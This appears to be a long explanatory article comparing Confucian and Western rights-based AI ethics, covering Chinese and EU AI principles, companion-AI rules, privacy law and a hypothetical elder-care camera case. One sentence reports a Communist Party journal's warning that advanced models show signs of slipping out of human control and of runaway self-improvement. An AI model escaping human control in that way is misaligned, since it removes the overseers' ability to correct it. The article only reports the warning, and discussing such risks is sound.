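# Comparative studies of Confucian and Western rights-based AI ethics

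## What do Confucian ethics and rights-based ethics say about the person?

Comparative studies of Confucian and Western AI ethics form a small field, mostly written since 2019, about the moral limits that East Asia and the West want to place on artificial intelligence. They usually compare China with the European Union. Scholars associate the West with rights-based AI ethics, the view that AI must first respect claims that each individual holds against others and the state, such as privacy and non-discrimination. They contrast this with Confucian ethics, a tradition going back to Confucius (551–479 BC) that centres on cultivating virtue within family, social and political roles. Many writers argue that countries differ over AI because they inherited different traditions.

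That explanation may be wrong. It is hard to test partly because "Confucian" can mean a philosophy, the policy of the Chinese government, or what people in East Asia want, and these can differ. For example, a philosopher may prize family harmony while a ministry pursues economic growth and a teenager in Taipei wants to be left alone.

### The rush of AI principles

The comparison arose from the dozens of AI principles documents that companies, ministries and campaign groups issued in the late 2010s. These documents list values meant to guide those who build and use AI, usually without legal force. Jessica Fjeld, who led a comparison of 36 of them, recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that by early 2018 they were "coming in waves" and that she wanted a yardstick. The EU's expert group and a committee under China's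 science ministry published lists in 2019.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) coded the values in 84 AI ethics documents and found considerable agreement. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Solidarity, the value closest to a concern for community, appeared in six. No value appeared in all 84, and the issuers disagreed about what each value meant, why it mattered, whom it bound and how to put it into practice.

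The sample limits how much this shows. Jobin and colleagues included only texts in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, searched Google with English phrases, and ended their search on 23 April 2019, about two months before the Chinese committee published. Their table of issuers has four Japanese entries and no Chinese ones. They acknowledged a possible bias towards English and warned against sacrificing cultural and moral pluralism for harmonised rules.

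Ziesche (2023), in *Stimuli from selected non-Western approaches to AI ethics*, counted 15 guidelines from Asia and one from Africa among the 167 in AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, last updated in April 2020. Only eleven entries in the archived list are labelled with an Asian country, so the 15 is approximate, but the imbalance is clear either way. Haas and Gießler (2020), in *In the realm of paper tigers*, found that most of the entries came from Europe and the United States, and that only ten had practical means of enforcement. A later review of 200 guidelines, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised, found that North America had produced the most.

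The complaint is fair, but a low count of Asian documents shows only who published in a language the compilers could read. It doesn't show whether Asian authors would have written something different. Answering that question requires knowing what Confucian and rights-based ethics say about the person AI is supposed to serve.

### The person as a bearer of claims

A right, as used here, is a claim. If Anna has a right that her landlord stay out of her flat, he owes it to her in particular to stay out. She can demand that he do so, complain if he doesn't, or waive the right and let him in. She doesn't need a special relationship with him or a record of good conduct to have this right.

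Philosophers call a right negative when it requires others to refrain from doing something, such as surveilling a person, and positive when it requires someone to provide something, such as schooling. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948, contains both kinds, protecting privacy in Article 12 and recognising a right to work in Article 23. It starts from the claim in Article 1 that "all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights."

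Immanuel Kant gave one influential account of why people hold such claims. He argued that a rational being can recognise the moral law and bind itself by it, a capacity he called autonomy, and that nobody may therefore treat such a being merely as a means. Autonomy is now used more loosely, mostly to mean running one's life by one's own judgement, and consent matters because it lets people do so. The AI principles that Jobin and colleagues sampled covered negative freedoms, such as freedom from manipulation, and positive ones, such as the freedom to flourish.

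Rights theory requires that each person count separately, so that a benefit to the family or the nation does not automatically cancel a wrong to one of its members. Critics often describe the holder of these rights as an atom, complete before meeting anyone else, and Buljan (2025), in *Human Rights and Confucian Values*, comes close to this when she contrasts an "atomistic individual" with the Confucian person. That description is too strong, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects marriage and the family (Article 16) and association (Article 20), and nobody can marry or associate alone. Buljan also notes that Martha Nussbaum, Amartya Sen and Charles Taylor have developed accounts of autonomy that give relationships a larger role.

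### The person in roles

The central virtue in Confucian ethics is *ren*, humaneness or benevolence, which a person can practise only towards someone else. *Li*, ritual propriety, supplies the norms of conduct for each role and occasion, such as how to greet a teacher, mourn a father, or tell a superior that he is mistaken. *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu, 2023) lists the tradition's five cardinal relationships as parent and child, husband and wife, older and younger siblings, ruler and minister, and friends. Most of these relationships are unequal. Obligation is strongest towards intimates and weakens with distance, but it extends beyond the family.

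Confucian ethics draws on the idea of a relational self, in which relationships and roles wholly or partly constitute a person. As a consequence, Kim (2025) writes in *Philosophizing in the Era of AI*, an individual's freedom in Confucian culture is inseparable from the well-being of a close-knit community such as the family. There is a large disagreement over whether roles constitute a person wholly or only partly. Most liberals can agree that roles help to make people who they are. But if nothing of a person remains apart from roles such as daughter, neighbour and colleague, it becomes hard to say who could hold a claim against all of those roles at once.

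A case Buljan takes from academic life shows the difference in practice. A professor's assistant, once his devoted student, published a harsh review of the professor's book on Kant, and the two stopped speaking. The assistant maintained that he had a right to point out the mistakes. On Buljan's Confucian reading, he had a duty to do so, but respectfully and in private, and he should have let the matter drop if the professor would not listen. Both views allow criticism, but they disagree about what the assistant owed to the man he was criticising. A reader may reasonably object that the Confucian answer is unfair to people who bought the book, since they might never learn of its mistakes.

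The ideal that governs such cases is harmony (*he*), in which different people or things adjust to one another to good effect without having to conform. In *Analects* 13.23, the exemplary person harmonises with others without becoming the same as them. The philosopher Chenyang Li treats harmony as an activity in which differences remain, and draws on a comparison with soup from the *Zuo zhuan*, an ancient chronicle. A cook balances water, vinegar, salt and meat, because adding only water to water would give no flavour. The chronicle applies the comparison to politics, holding that when a ruler approves of a flawed plan, a good minister should point out the flaw.

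Harmony in the classical texts therefore does not justify silencing people, but it still involves differences within a hierarchy. The minister may correct the ruler, but the text contains no discussion of whether there should be a ruler, and the soup analogy does not establish who gets to judge whether an adjustment has had a "good effect".

### Can a Confucian accept rights?

Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, two American philosophers who developed what they call Confucian role ethics, argue that rights theories rest on a fiction. Roughly, their argument is that these theories assign rights to individuals who can be described apart from their relationships. They think no such individuals exist, because to be a person is, in Rosemont's phrase, "to be one-in-relation-with-another". They conclude that moral and political thought would do better with another vocabulary. Buljan reports that Rosemont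 thought rights were foreign to China and also that theories built on them are flawed anywhere.

The comparison shows that the free-standing individual is a philosophical assumption, which Western writers cannot simply take for granted when they draft rules for the world. It also shows that the language of rights is poorly suited to goods such as affection. A mother may have a claim to her son's money but hardly to his affection, and much of a good life consists of goods of that kind.

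The relational account of the person is weaker as an argument against rights. A rights claim requires only someone who can be wronged, and a daughter can be wronged *as a daughter*, whether or not she has a self that is prior to her family relationships. Role ethics also has trouble with bad roles. Zhu reports Kathleen Higgins's objection that strong demands to conform can oppress sexual minorities and others who fill their roles in unusual ways, and adds that a location-tracking app bought out of care for a partner can become a means of coercion. Daniel Bell, who is sympathetic to Confucianism, concedes that role obligations need to be limited by more fundamental moral principles. Human rights are an obvious candidate for those principles.

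Joseph Chan, a political theorist from Hong Kong, argued in 1999 that Confucians can accept rights as a fallback. In a good relationship, people act from care and never mention what they are due. But when a relationship fails, the weaker party needs protection that does not depend on the other's goodwill. Marriage is the standard example. Spouses who constantly cite their rights are already in trouble, but each is better off having those rights if affection dies. Buljan cites a related observation by the philosopher Justin Tiwald that people typically assert rights only after something has gone wrong.

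Chan's argument shows that one can put virtue first and still want legal rights. But if rights are a last resort, somebody must first decide that the relationship has failed, and a domineering father or a corrupt official is unlikely to admit it. The person under his authority must be able to invoke the right while he still insists that all is well, which makes it more than a last resort. Also, if rights are justified by protecting good relationships, it is unclear what a Confucian should say about the right to leave a tolerable family, or to live in a way that cultivates no virtue.

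The classical Confucian texts can be used to argue for or against human rights. Mencius, the most influential early follower of Confucius, held that a ruler must secure people's livelihoods before asking them to be good, and he justified removing a ruler who failed them. Sungmoon Kim, whom Buljan follows here, points out that Mencius left the removal to a small group of aristocrats. Mencius's position therefore resembles a right to subsistence backed by a right of revolt, but the people had no standing to enforce the ruler's duty, as a right would have given them. Buljan concludes that Confucian texts do not support human rights if these rest solely on individual autonomy, but do support them if they derive from membership in a community whose members are responsible for one another. This is sensible, though it turns the disagreement into one about how to define human rights. Two people may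 endorse the same list of rights for different reasons and disagree only when a community's good conflicts with a member's wishes.

Philosophical accounts of the person do not establish what the Chinese government believes. At the 1993 UN conference on human rights in Vienna, the head of its delegation, Liu Huaqiu, argued that ideas of rights depend on a country's history, culture and stage of development, so no country should impose its own model. A nationalist or a Marxist could make that argument without relying on Confucianism. If May Sim is right that Confucian values support civil and political rights as well as economic ones, governments that play down civil and political rights cannot claim Confucius as their authority. Philosophical accounts also do not establish how people live. Buljan cites a study by Yeh and Yang of adolescents in Taiwanese families, who showed both individual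 and relational autonomy.

### An illustration: a camera in a parent's home

In a hypothetical case, Mrs Lin is 81, lives alone and has fallen once in her kitchen. Her son and daughter want to install a camera with AI software that learns her routine and alerts their phones when she falls or fails to get up.

Someone who reasons from rights asks first whether Mrs Lin agrees to the camera. They also ask whether she knows what it records and who can see it, whether she can switch it off, and whether a less intrusive device, such as an alarm pendant, would be enough. Her children's worry is a good reason to ask her, but it doesn't give them a right to film her. Her positive rights matter too. Article 25 of the Universal Declaration includes a right to security in old age, and a society that leaves her with no other help has already limited her choice about the camera.

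A Confucian asks first what it means to be a good son or daughter to her. Zhu sets out a test from Daniel Bell and Pei Wang that fits the case closely. Technology deserves support when it frees people to spend time caring for their parents with love, and restriction when it takes over the caring, as with a cute robot that parents come to care about more than their own children. So everything turns on what the children do with the reassurance the camera gives them. (Writers close to the tradition differ on the robot. Kim thinks the authenticity of a machine's affection may matter less to a lonely old person than we assume.)

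The two views agree on a good deal, and this case gives little reason to think that Confucian ethics puts less weight on an old woman's privacy. Hiding the camera in a bookcase is wrong under both. In rights-based ethics it is wrong because Mrs Lin never consented, and in Confucian ethics because it treats a mother like a suspect. If she is of sound mind and says no, the Confucian hierarchy also supports her refusal, since it places parents above children. *Analects* 4.18 advises children who disagree with their parents to object gently and, if that fails, to remain respectful.

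The two views differ over what happens next. Suppose Mrs Lin agrees, the system works perfectly, and her children stop coming on Sundays. Her rights are intact, but they have failed her as a son and a daughter. Or suppose she agrees only because she does not want to be a burden. A defender of rights will suspect that she was pressured and did not really consent. A Confucian may see a mother accommodating her family, as family members should, and here Higgins's worry about oppressive roles applies. If the son later uses the footage to police her visitors and her spending, then on Chan's Confucian view Mrs Lin could stop appealing to his filial feeling and insist on her right to have the camera removed.

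## What did the comparisons of AI principles find on community and harmony?

Two comparative studies found harmony in Chinese writing about AI, but mostly harmony between people and machines. *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (Gal, 2019) studied attitudes to AI and robots in South Korea, China and Japan. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compared China's 2019 governance principles with the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. Several of the sharper contrasts with Europe look weaker when one reads the documents themselves, though East Asian documents should give community and harmony more weight than Western ones if inherited traditions shape AI ethics.

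### Tools and partners in East Asia

Gal's chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, edited by Dubber, Pasquale and Das (2020), places each country on a tool-partner spectrum, according to whether people there treat AI and robots as instruments or as companions. Gal used three kinds of evidence: policies and ethical principles, academic thought and local practices, and popular culture. The spectrum has no unit of measurement, so each placement is a judgement about which evidence counts most.

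*Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, Heath's (2020) summary of Gal's chapter of the same title, reports that Gal put South Korea in the tool range because its policies set humans clearly above machines. A government agency's April 2018 guidelines made developers responsible for removing bias and providers responsible for assessing social harm, and called for AI without "antisocial" characteristics. Korean television dramas, however, cast robots as relatives, friends and lovers. The Korean public may be closer to the partner end than Korean policy is. In a survey cited in Nautilus' *What the US Could Learn from Asia's Robot Revolution*, 92 percent of Korean participants thought robots should have social roles, while 53 percent of American participants saw robots as tools.

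China's government and companies also sit towards the tool end. The closest match in the chapter to the standard contrast with rights-based AI ethics is a national engineering ethics textbook. Heath reports that it puts responsibility before freedom, obligation before rights, the group before the individual, and harmony before conflict. The textbook is good evidence of what Chinese engineering students are supposed to learn, but weaker evidence of what they believe. Its ranking is also not necessarily Confucian, since a Marxist could have written the same one, and "harmony before conflict" doesn't fit the classical ideal very well, since the good minister in the *Zuo zhuan* contradicts his ruler. The chapter also covers the government's twelve "core socialist values", which the head of the technology company Baidu wanted to bring into the international debate.

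Gal placed Japan in the partner range, citing cartoons with friendly robots, such as *Astro Boy*, and the religious rites that some owners hold for broken Aibo robot dogs. But Gal found that Japanese policy was also moving towards the tool end. In all three countries, then, officials lean towards treating AI as a tool, while some popular culture portrays it as a partner. A single placement for China or Japan hides this difference, which is at least as striking as the differences between countries.

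One result is what Gal calls the Anthropomorphized Tools Paradox, in which developers give a tool the traits of a desirable partner and people then treat it as a partner. Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce, modelled on a teenage girl, had more than 660 million users, who according to Gal often saw it as a friend or love interest. Gal also objects that such products objectify women, and classes both problems as "antisocial" development.

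### Whose orders should a machine follow?

The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) published a code of ethics for AI in 2018, after protests over its involvement in autonomous weapons. The code's third principle requires AI to follow humans' explicit and implicit intentions. When several people are involved, the AI should follow the person with the highest priority or the closest relationship.

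This looks Confucian because it ranks people by status and closeness, but it leaves unclear which kind of status counts. Suppose Mrs Lin tells the camera system in her flat to stop recording, and her son, who pays for it, tells it to continue. Confucianism ranks the parent higher. Under this rule, the system should obey her if parents have priority, or him if the contract holder does. "Closest relationship" is also unclear, since it might only mean the person who talks to the device most often.

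Heath reports Gal's objection that such a rule could reinforce power structures and discrimination, and that it conflicts with the government guidelines, under which developers should eliminate social bias. In an office where nearly all the managers are men, for example, a machine that always puts the manager's orders first will nearly always put a man's orders first. Any machine with several users needs some way to settle conflicting orders, but it can use rank to decide who chooses the room temperature without also using rank to decide whether it may film the trainee.

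The rule is also only partly Confucian, because Confucianism expects subordinates to object when a superior is wrong, and a machine that follows the highest-ranking person never objects. It is unclear whether the drafters at KAIST had Confucius in mind.

Gal's chapter therefore gives little support to a contrast between Confucian and Western ethics. It compares three East Asian countries with one another and puts no Western country on the spectrum. The religious ideas in Heath's account of the chapter are the Buddhist idea that everything can be cultivated towards enlightenment and the Shinto idea that spirits can dwell in objects. The index to Dubber and colleagues' volume lists Shinto belief and "techno-animism" under the chapter's pages but has no entry for Confucius or Confucianism, though an index can miss passing mentions. The Shinto explanation is also open to dispute, since Gygi,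 in *Robot Companions*, questions the ideology behind the claim that ancient animism makes Japanese people accept robots.

### Harmony with machines

Gal found strong interest among Chinese academics in AI as a partner. The clearest example is the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, a project led by Yi Zeng, a professor in Beijing, which aims at mutual respect, empathy and altruism between humans and AI. Under these principles, humans should not be biased against machines, and AI should have privacy. The inclusion of privacy for AI is at odds with the common belief that privacy matters little in Chinese ethics. It is also hard to derive from either tradition, because a defender of rights would first need to know whether a machine can be wronged, and a Confucian would need to know what role it occupies.

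Zeng also helped to draft the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* of May 2019, which mention a philosophy of "optimising symbiosis". In an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Gal reports Zeng's explanation that the phrase refers to harmony in Chinese philosophy, where life forms evolve together rather than compete. Gal also compares the three official sets of Chinese principles from May and June 2019 with international ones, and judges that they largely agree, with "human-machine harmony" one of the few differences.

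Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, surveys Chinese official documents and philosophers and sees many references to Confucian thought in the ethical norms that China's expert committee issued in 2021, including harmony between people and computers and the practice of self-reflection. But the classical passages on harmony are about people who differ from one another, and a computer that does as its owner says offers no differing view. The word "harmony" also has a more recent source, since President Hu Jintao promoted a "harmonious society" from 2004, as Di Toro notes.

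The philosophers in the survey draw on Daoism and Buddhism as much as on Confucius. Song Bing argues that none of the three traditions puts humans at the top of the universe, and that this has helped make China relatively relaxed about powerful AI. The Confucians disagree with one another. Chenyang Li thinks that Confucian ethics, which already accepts different degrees of moral attainment, has room for AI as a moral agent. Gan Chunsong is much more cautious, because in his view people become moral through the joys and frustrations of learning from a teacher, and they lose that experience if they hand learning over to AI.

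Di Toro finds another difference between China and Europe. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines give human beings a "moral status of primacy", while a 2022 Chinese position paper calls for "people-centered" AI and does not mention primacy. The contrast is weak, because a policy centred on people also puts people first, and China's 2021 norms make humans ultimately responsible for what AI does.

### China's eight principles and the EU's seven requirements

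In 2019, an expert group presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which set seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

Ten weeks later, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence published its *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which, like the earlier document, is not law. Its eight headings are harmony and human-friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance.

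Fung and Etienne argue that the Chinese and European lists look alike but serve different purposes. On their reading, the Chinese principles describe an ideal and encourage people to move towards it, in keeping with a Confucian belief in virtuous government. The European requirements set limits so that AI does not harm individuals. They trace these limits to the Enlightenment, Kant and the memory of totalitarianism, and say Europeans learned to fear what a state can do in the name of the community.

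Most of Fung and Etienne's evidence is the wording of the principles. They note that the word "promote" is everywhere in the Chinese text, and some form of it does occur fourteen times in the English version. "Harmony" occurs only twice, in the first heading and once below it, in the phrase "human-machine harmony". Fung and Etienne explain harmony as a balance that people reach by controlling extreme passions and avoiding conflict, but nothing in the principle concerns citizens' passions.

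Their best-known contrast is between duty and aspiration. They write that for Europeans AI "must" be fair, while the Chinese principles aim to eliminate prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible". The phrase "as much as possible" appears in the English text that *China Daily* carried, but not in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), an independent version from Stanford University, which simply says to eliminate bias and discrimination. So the contrast may come from a translator rather than from the committee.

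The European wording is also less strict than the word "must" suggests. *Seven principles for achieving trustworthy AI*, a digest of the guidelines by the Luxembourg research institute LIST, uses "should" for most of the requirements. Under the guidelines themselves, developers should remove discriminatory bias when they collect data "where possible", which is close to the supposedly typical Chinese phrase. Fung and Etienne's view is better supported on transparency. Both translations of the Chinese principles refer to improving it continuously, rather than to a threshold that a system has to meet.

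They also contrast whom each side wants to include, with the Europeans naming groups of people at risk and the Chinese naming industries and regions. The texts mostly support this. The passage of the European guidelines that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces mentions children, people with disabilities and others who have historically been disadvantaged. The Chinese text lists no such groups and calls for upgrading all industries and narrowing regional disparities. The same principle names four kinds of development. Three of them, green, coordinated and shared development, had been Communist Party planning goals since 2015, and those goals are a more direct source than Confucius.

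But Fung and Etienne overstate the difference by cutting a quotation short. They write that the EU protects vulnerable persons, while China prescribes inclusive development through "better education and training, support". The committee's text continues "to the vulnerable groups". So the Chinese principles also cover vulnerable people, although they don't define who is vulnerable and they offer help in adapting to AI rather than protection from it.

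The comparison leaves out the relational side of the European passage. The passage singles out relationships in which one party has more power or information, such as those between employers and workers or businesses and consumers. A Confucian would recognise this concern, because Confucian ethics holds that the stronger party in an unequal relationship has duties to the weaker.

The broadest claim is that China promotes good while Europe prevents harm. Fung and Etienne write that Confucian harmony leaves little room for constraining rules, apart from a stern warning about the illegal use of personal data. But the Chinese text contains other constraints. It makes respect for human rights a premise of AI development, protects an individual's "rights to know and to choose", calls for ways for people to withdraw consent to the use of their data, and prohibits using AI for illegal activities.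 Fung and Etienne acknowledge some of these prohibitions in their conclusion. The European document includes the well-being of society and the environment among its seven requirements. The two documents differ in emphasis, but a reader would have trouble telling from the headings alone which one was Confucian.

Fung and Etienne conclude that the Chinese and European principles are complementary and that countries should adopt both, with help from international standards bodies. They are hopeful partly because AI researchers everywhere share a scientific training. Adopting both works when the principles cover different things and a system can satisfy both, for example by closing a regional gap while protecting disabled applicants. But suppose a lending system brings credit to poor provinces for the first time and wrongly rejects disabled applicants more often than others. On Fung and Etienne's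 own reading, the European rule means holding the system back until it is fair, while the Chinese rule allows a bank to release it and keep improving it, so a bank that had adopted both would still not know whether to release it.

### China's later rules

In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued binding rules on AI services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Roeingh (2026) goes through them article by article in *Love, Simulated*. Providers may not pander to users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or harm their relationships with real people. Replacing social interaction must not be a goal of the service. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or other close virtual relationships, and they must give every user a reminder after two hours of use.

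The rules took effect on 15 July. Alibaba closed its companion service at once, and ByteDance gave the roughly 345 million monthly users of its Doubao app three months to move their data to a sister app. Some people mourned AI characters they had modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved.

This fits what Gal observed in 2019. Chinese policy has moved further towards treating AI as a tool, while millions of Chinese users wanted AI partners. It also looks like an official answer to the Anthropomorphized Tools Paradox, but only a partial one, because adults may still have AI companions.

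A Confucian could defend the rules by arguing that technology should not crowd out human relationships. But Roeingh reports that observers have linked the rules to China's falling birth rate, and that in September 2026 the European Commission proposed its own law against designs that make minors emotionally dependent on AI. Concern about lonely teenagers therefore does not seem to depend on Confucian values.

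The rules don't fit the general pattern Fung and Etienne describe, in which China prefers promotion to prohibition. Here China has the outright bans, and Roeingh finds that European protection has fallen short of the Chinese standard on several key points. The EU's AI Act bans manipulation only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, which is hard to show when dependence builds up slowly. One case does not reverse the general pattern, but it shows that the preference for promotion is not a fixed feature of Chinese governance.

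Fung and Etienne also wrote that the Chinese principles "are not paths to regulation", but there was reason to doubt this even in 2019. The day after the principles were published, Zhang (2019), in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, reported that experts expected them to guide lawmakers as well as scientists. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Fung and Etienne's narrower prediction in the same paper was more accurate. They expected China to hold off on broad rules until AI was in wide use and had done serious harm in specific areas, and the companion rules roughly followed that course.

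Fung and Etienne wrote that the Chinese population had little interest in thinking about existential risk, the danger that AI might destroy humanity, and that the government was concerned with what AI was doing rather than what it might become. The claim about the government was already doubtful, because the eighth principle of 2019 calls for continuous research into the risks of "higher level" AI. By 2022 the government was urging other states to plan for worst-case scenarios, in the position paper that Di Toro discusses. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control and that runaway self-improvement could threaten human survival. However, the Party's journal is poor evidence of what ordinary people think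 about, so Fung and Etienne may still be right about them.

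## Do privacy and individual consent count for less in China?

On paper, Chinese law now protects privacy and consent against companies about as strictly as European law does, but much less against the state. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) described an early form of this difference. It is mostly about what the Chinese government wants from AI in war, the economy and public administration, and it treats privacy and medicine as the two most developed ethical debates.

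Roberts and colleagues make only a small claim about culture. They write that a full comparison is beyond the article's scope, but they expect Chinese principles to put more weight on social responsibility and community relations, and less on individual rights. They explain in a footnote that by "China" they mean the national government's approach, so their findings don't describe Confucian philosophy or, for the most part, what Chinese people want.

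### What Chinese people want

In 2018 Robin Li, a co-founder of Baidu, said that Chinese people were "more open or less sensitive" about privacy and would often trade it for convenience, safety and efficiency. Chinese social media users reacted furiously. Roberts and colleagues argue that some Western commentators had mistaken Li's view for the public's, and they cite two surveys against it. In one, by the Internet Society of China, 54 percent of respondents called personal data breaches a severe problem. In the other, by the China Consumers Association, 85 percent had experienced some kind of data leak.

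The backlash is better evidence against Li than the surveys are. Someone can hand over her address book for a free app and still be angry when a thief sells it, so people can worry about leaks and still make the trade Li described. The 85 percent figure measures poor security rather than attitudes. Neither figure is paired with a European one, so they can't show that Chinese people care as much about privacy as Europeans do, though they make it hard to believe that most Chinese are indifferent.

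The Chinese word for privacy, *yinsi*, has also changed in meaning. In *Authoritarian Privacy*, Jia (2024) notes that its classical counterparts had to do with indecency and that modern dictionaries still connect it with secrets and shame, while the legal term has moved close to international definitions. The ethicist Lü Yao-Huai argued in 2005 that ordinary Chinese ideas of privacy had changed greatly since the 1980s and now combined an older concern for family and state with a Western concern for individual rights. If Lü was right, any claim about "the Chinese view of privacy" should specify the period it describes.

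Fung and Etienne claim that Chinese citizens readily accept the state's full access to their data. They attribute this to high trust in government, which they think comes from a Confucian tradition of respecting the heads of state and family and has grown stronger with the economy. They compare the state's access to the way Chinese parents routinely look at their children's personal information to guide them.

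Some evidence suggests that they do. According to DigiChina's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021), many Chinese citizens seemed fairly untroubled when the government, rather than a company, collected their data. But it also reports that citizens were contesting facial recognition and other surveillance, sometimes in court, and that some cities had responded with bans. Roberts and colleagues mention a nationwide survey that found high approval of social credit systems, which blacklist or score people and firms for their conduct. They caution that the survey translated the term badly and may have measured a lack of awareness rather than support.

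Acceptance is also hard to measure in a country where people cannot refuse and may not feel safe complaining. Fung and Etienne themselves report that trust in government is low in Japan, which they describe as having a similar Buddhist and Confucian culture, so a Confucian inheritance alone can't produce that trust.

### Companies and the state

In May 2018 a Chinese standards committee issued the Personal Information Security Specification, which added detail to the privacy rules of the 2017 Cybersecurity Law. It defined sensitive information very broadly, and one commentator thought parts of it were more onerous than the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect the same year. One of the drafters rejected the comparison because the Specification was a voluntary standard. Even so, Baidu and the payment company Alipay had to overhaul their data policies because they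 had not complied with its spirit.

Roberts and colleagues found that these limits bound companies far more than the government. The rules exempted data collection for security, health and "significant public interests", terms that officials could interpret very broadly. The rules therefore protected people as consumers but not as citizens. Officials could reprimand a shopping app for collecting too much data while collecting more themselves. Roberts and colleagues suspected that companies that helped the government to govern would escape such reprimands.

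Roberts and colleagues concede that the GDPR also has a public-interest exemption, and that it is poorly defined and often neglected in practice. They therefore argue that the main difference lies in the courts. European judges can decide what a vague exemption means and whether a law is permissible, while Chinese judges are supervised by the legislature and, in practice, are subject to the Party.

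Suppose the police in Lyon and the police in Chengdu both store the face of everyone who walks past a railway station, and both cite public security. A commuter in Lyon can ask a court whether this is necessary, and the police must stop if they lose. A commuter in Chengdu may find a law that seems to support her, but according to DigiChina's analysis, Chinese courts are reluctant to take on national security matters, and formal challenges to administrative action seldom succeed. Whether the cameras stay depends mainly on what more senior officials want. This argument is about institutions and would apply equally to a country with no Confucian past.

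### The law since 2020

Roberts and colleagues thought China was unlikely to codify privacy protections against government intrusion in the near future. But in May 2020, a few weeks before their article came out, China's legislature adopted a Civil Code that included such protections, at least on paper. Article 1032 gives every natural person a right to privacy that covers "private space, private activities, and private information" (China Justice Observer's translation, *Civil Code of the People’s Republic of China*, 2020). Article 1039 requires state bodies to keep confidential any personal information they learn in their work.

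The Personal Information Protection Law followed in August 2021. DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021) gives the full text. The law requires anyone who handles personal information to have the person's consent or one of six other grounds, such as a contract or a public health emergency. Consent must be informed, voluntary and explicit, and people can withdraw it. Sensitive information, which includes health, biometric and location data, needs separate consent. A company may not turn away a customer who refuses consent unless it needs the data to provide the service. This rule is a fairly direct answer to Robin Li, since it stops companies from making people give up privacy in exchange for convenience.

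Chinese law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of a company's annual revenue in grave cases. The GDPR's maximum is 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR also treats consent as only one of several legal grounds for using data, so organizations in Europe can sometimes use personal data without it.

The Chinese law has a separate section on state bodies. They may collect only what their statutory duties require, and they must notify people unless notice would impede those duties. Cameras in public places must serve public security and have clear signs. But when a state body breaks these rules, it is up to its superiors or the department responsible for data protection to order a correction and discipline the officials. In *China's emerging data protection framework*, Creemers (2022) concludes that the law puts no meaningful constraints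 on the state's collection and use of data, although it clearly resembles data protection laws elsewhere. So the main finding of Roberts and colleagues still holds, even though the state now has written rules to follow.

The rules do sometimes restrain officials. Jia describes how a national legislative office declared that some local regulations letting traffic police search drivers' phones were unlawful because they violated citizens' "freedom and privacy of correspondence". In this case the central government was correcting local government, which fits Jia's wider argument that China's leaders adopted privacy law to preserve their surveillance state. In Jia's account, the central government appears as the guardian of privacy by protecting people from data thieves, greedy firms and sloppy local officials, and this softens criticism of its own intrusions.

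If Jia is right, the growth of Chinese privacy law is evidence that the public values privacy, because a government gains little credit for protecting something nobody values. Jia supports this with a series of data scandals and with Party statements that describe invasions of privacy as a source of social instability. The growth of the law is stronger evidence than the two surveys, since it shows what the government thought it had to do.

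In the case of Mrs Lin and the camera in her flat, China's Personal Information Protection Law would bind the camera's maker but not her son, because it doesn't apply to people who handle information for family affairs. (The GDPR has a similar exception.) But Article 1033 of the Civil Code forbids any individual to photograph another person's home or private activities without express consent, unless the law provides otherwise, and it makes no exception for family members. If her son hides the camera in the bookcase, she has a legal claim against him, because the Code doesn't treat his family role as a substitute for her consent.

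The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal compliance rules, notes that Article 8 also requires independent oversight. National data protection authorities and courts do most of the enforcement. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) disputes that this system grew out of respect for universal rights. It argues that the EU mainly wanted to contain technological disruption and manage risk centrally. That may be true of the legislators' motives, but people in the EU can still enforce their right to see the data held about them.

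*EADC* (2026), a study of whether language models comply with Chinese and European rules, still uses the standard contrast, associating the EU with individual rights and procedural safeguards, and China with social responsibility and security. Procedural safeguards distinguish the EU from China better than individual rights do, because Chinese law also gives individuals rights to see, correct and delete their data. Security continues to grow in importance in China. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 require AI ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments.

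### Free check-ups in the villages

The clearest example in Roberts and colleagues of the community coming before the individual is a medical one. About 130 companies signed agreements with Chinese local governments to give rural people free check-ups, which included blood and urine tests, blood pressure readings and electrocardiograms. One of the companies was WeDoctor, backed by the technology company Tencent. Without asking the villagers, the system linked their results to a personal identification number and uploaded them to WeDoctor's cloud, where the company used them to train its AI products. One of these products suggests diagnoses and treatments to village doctors, using a database of more than 5,000 symptoms and 2,000 diseases.

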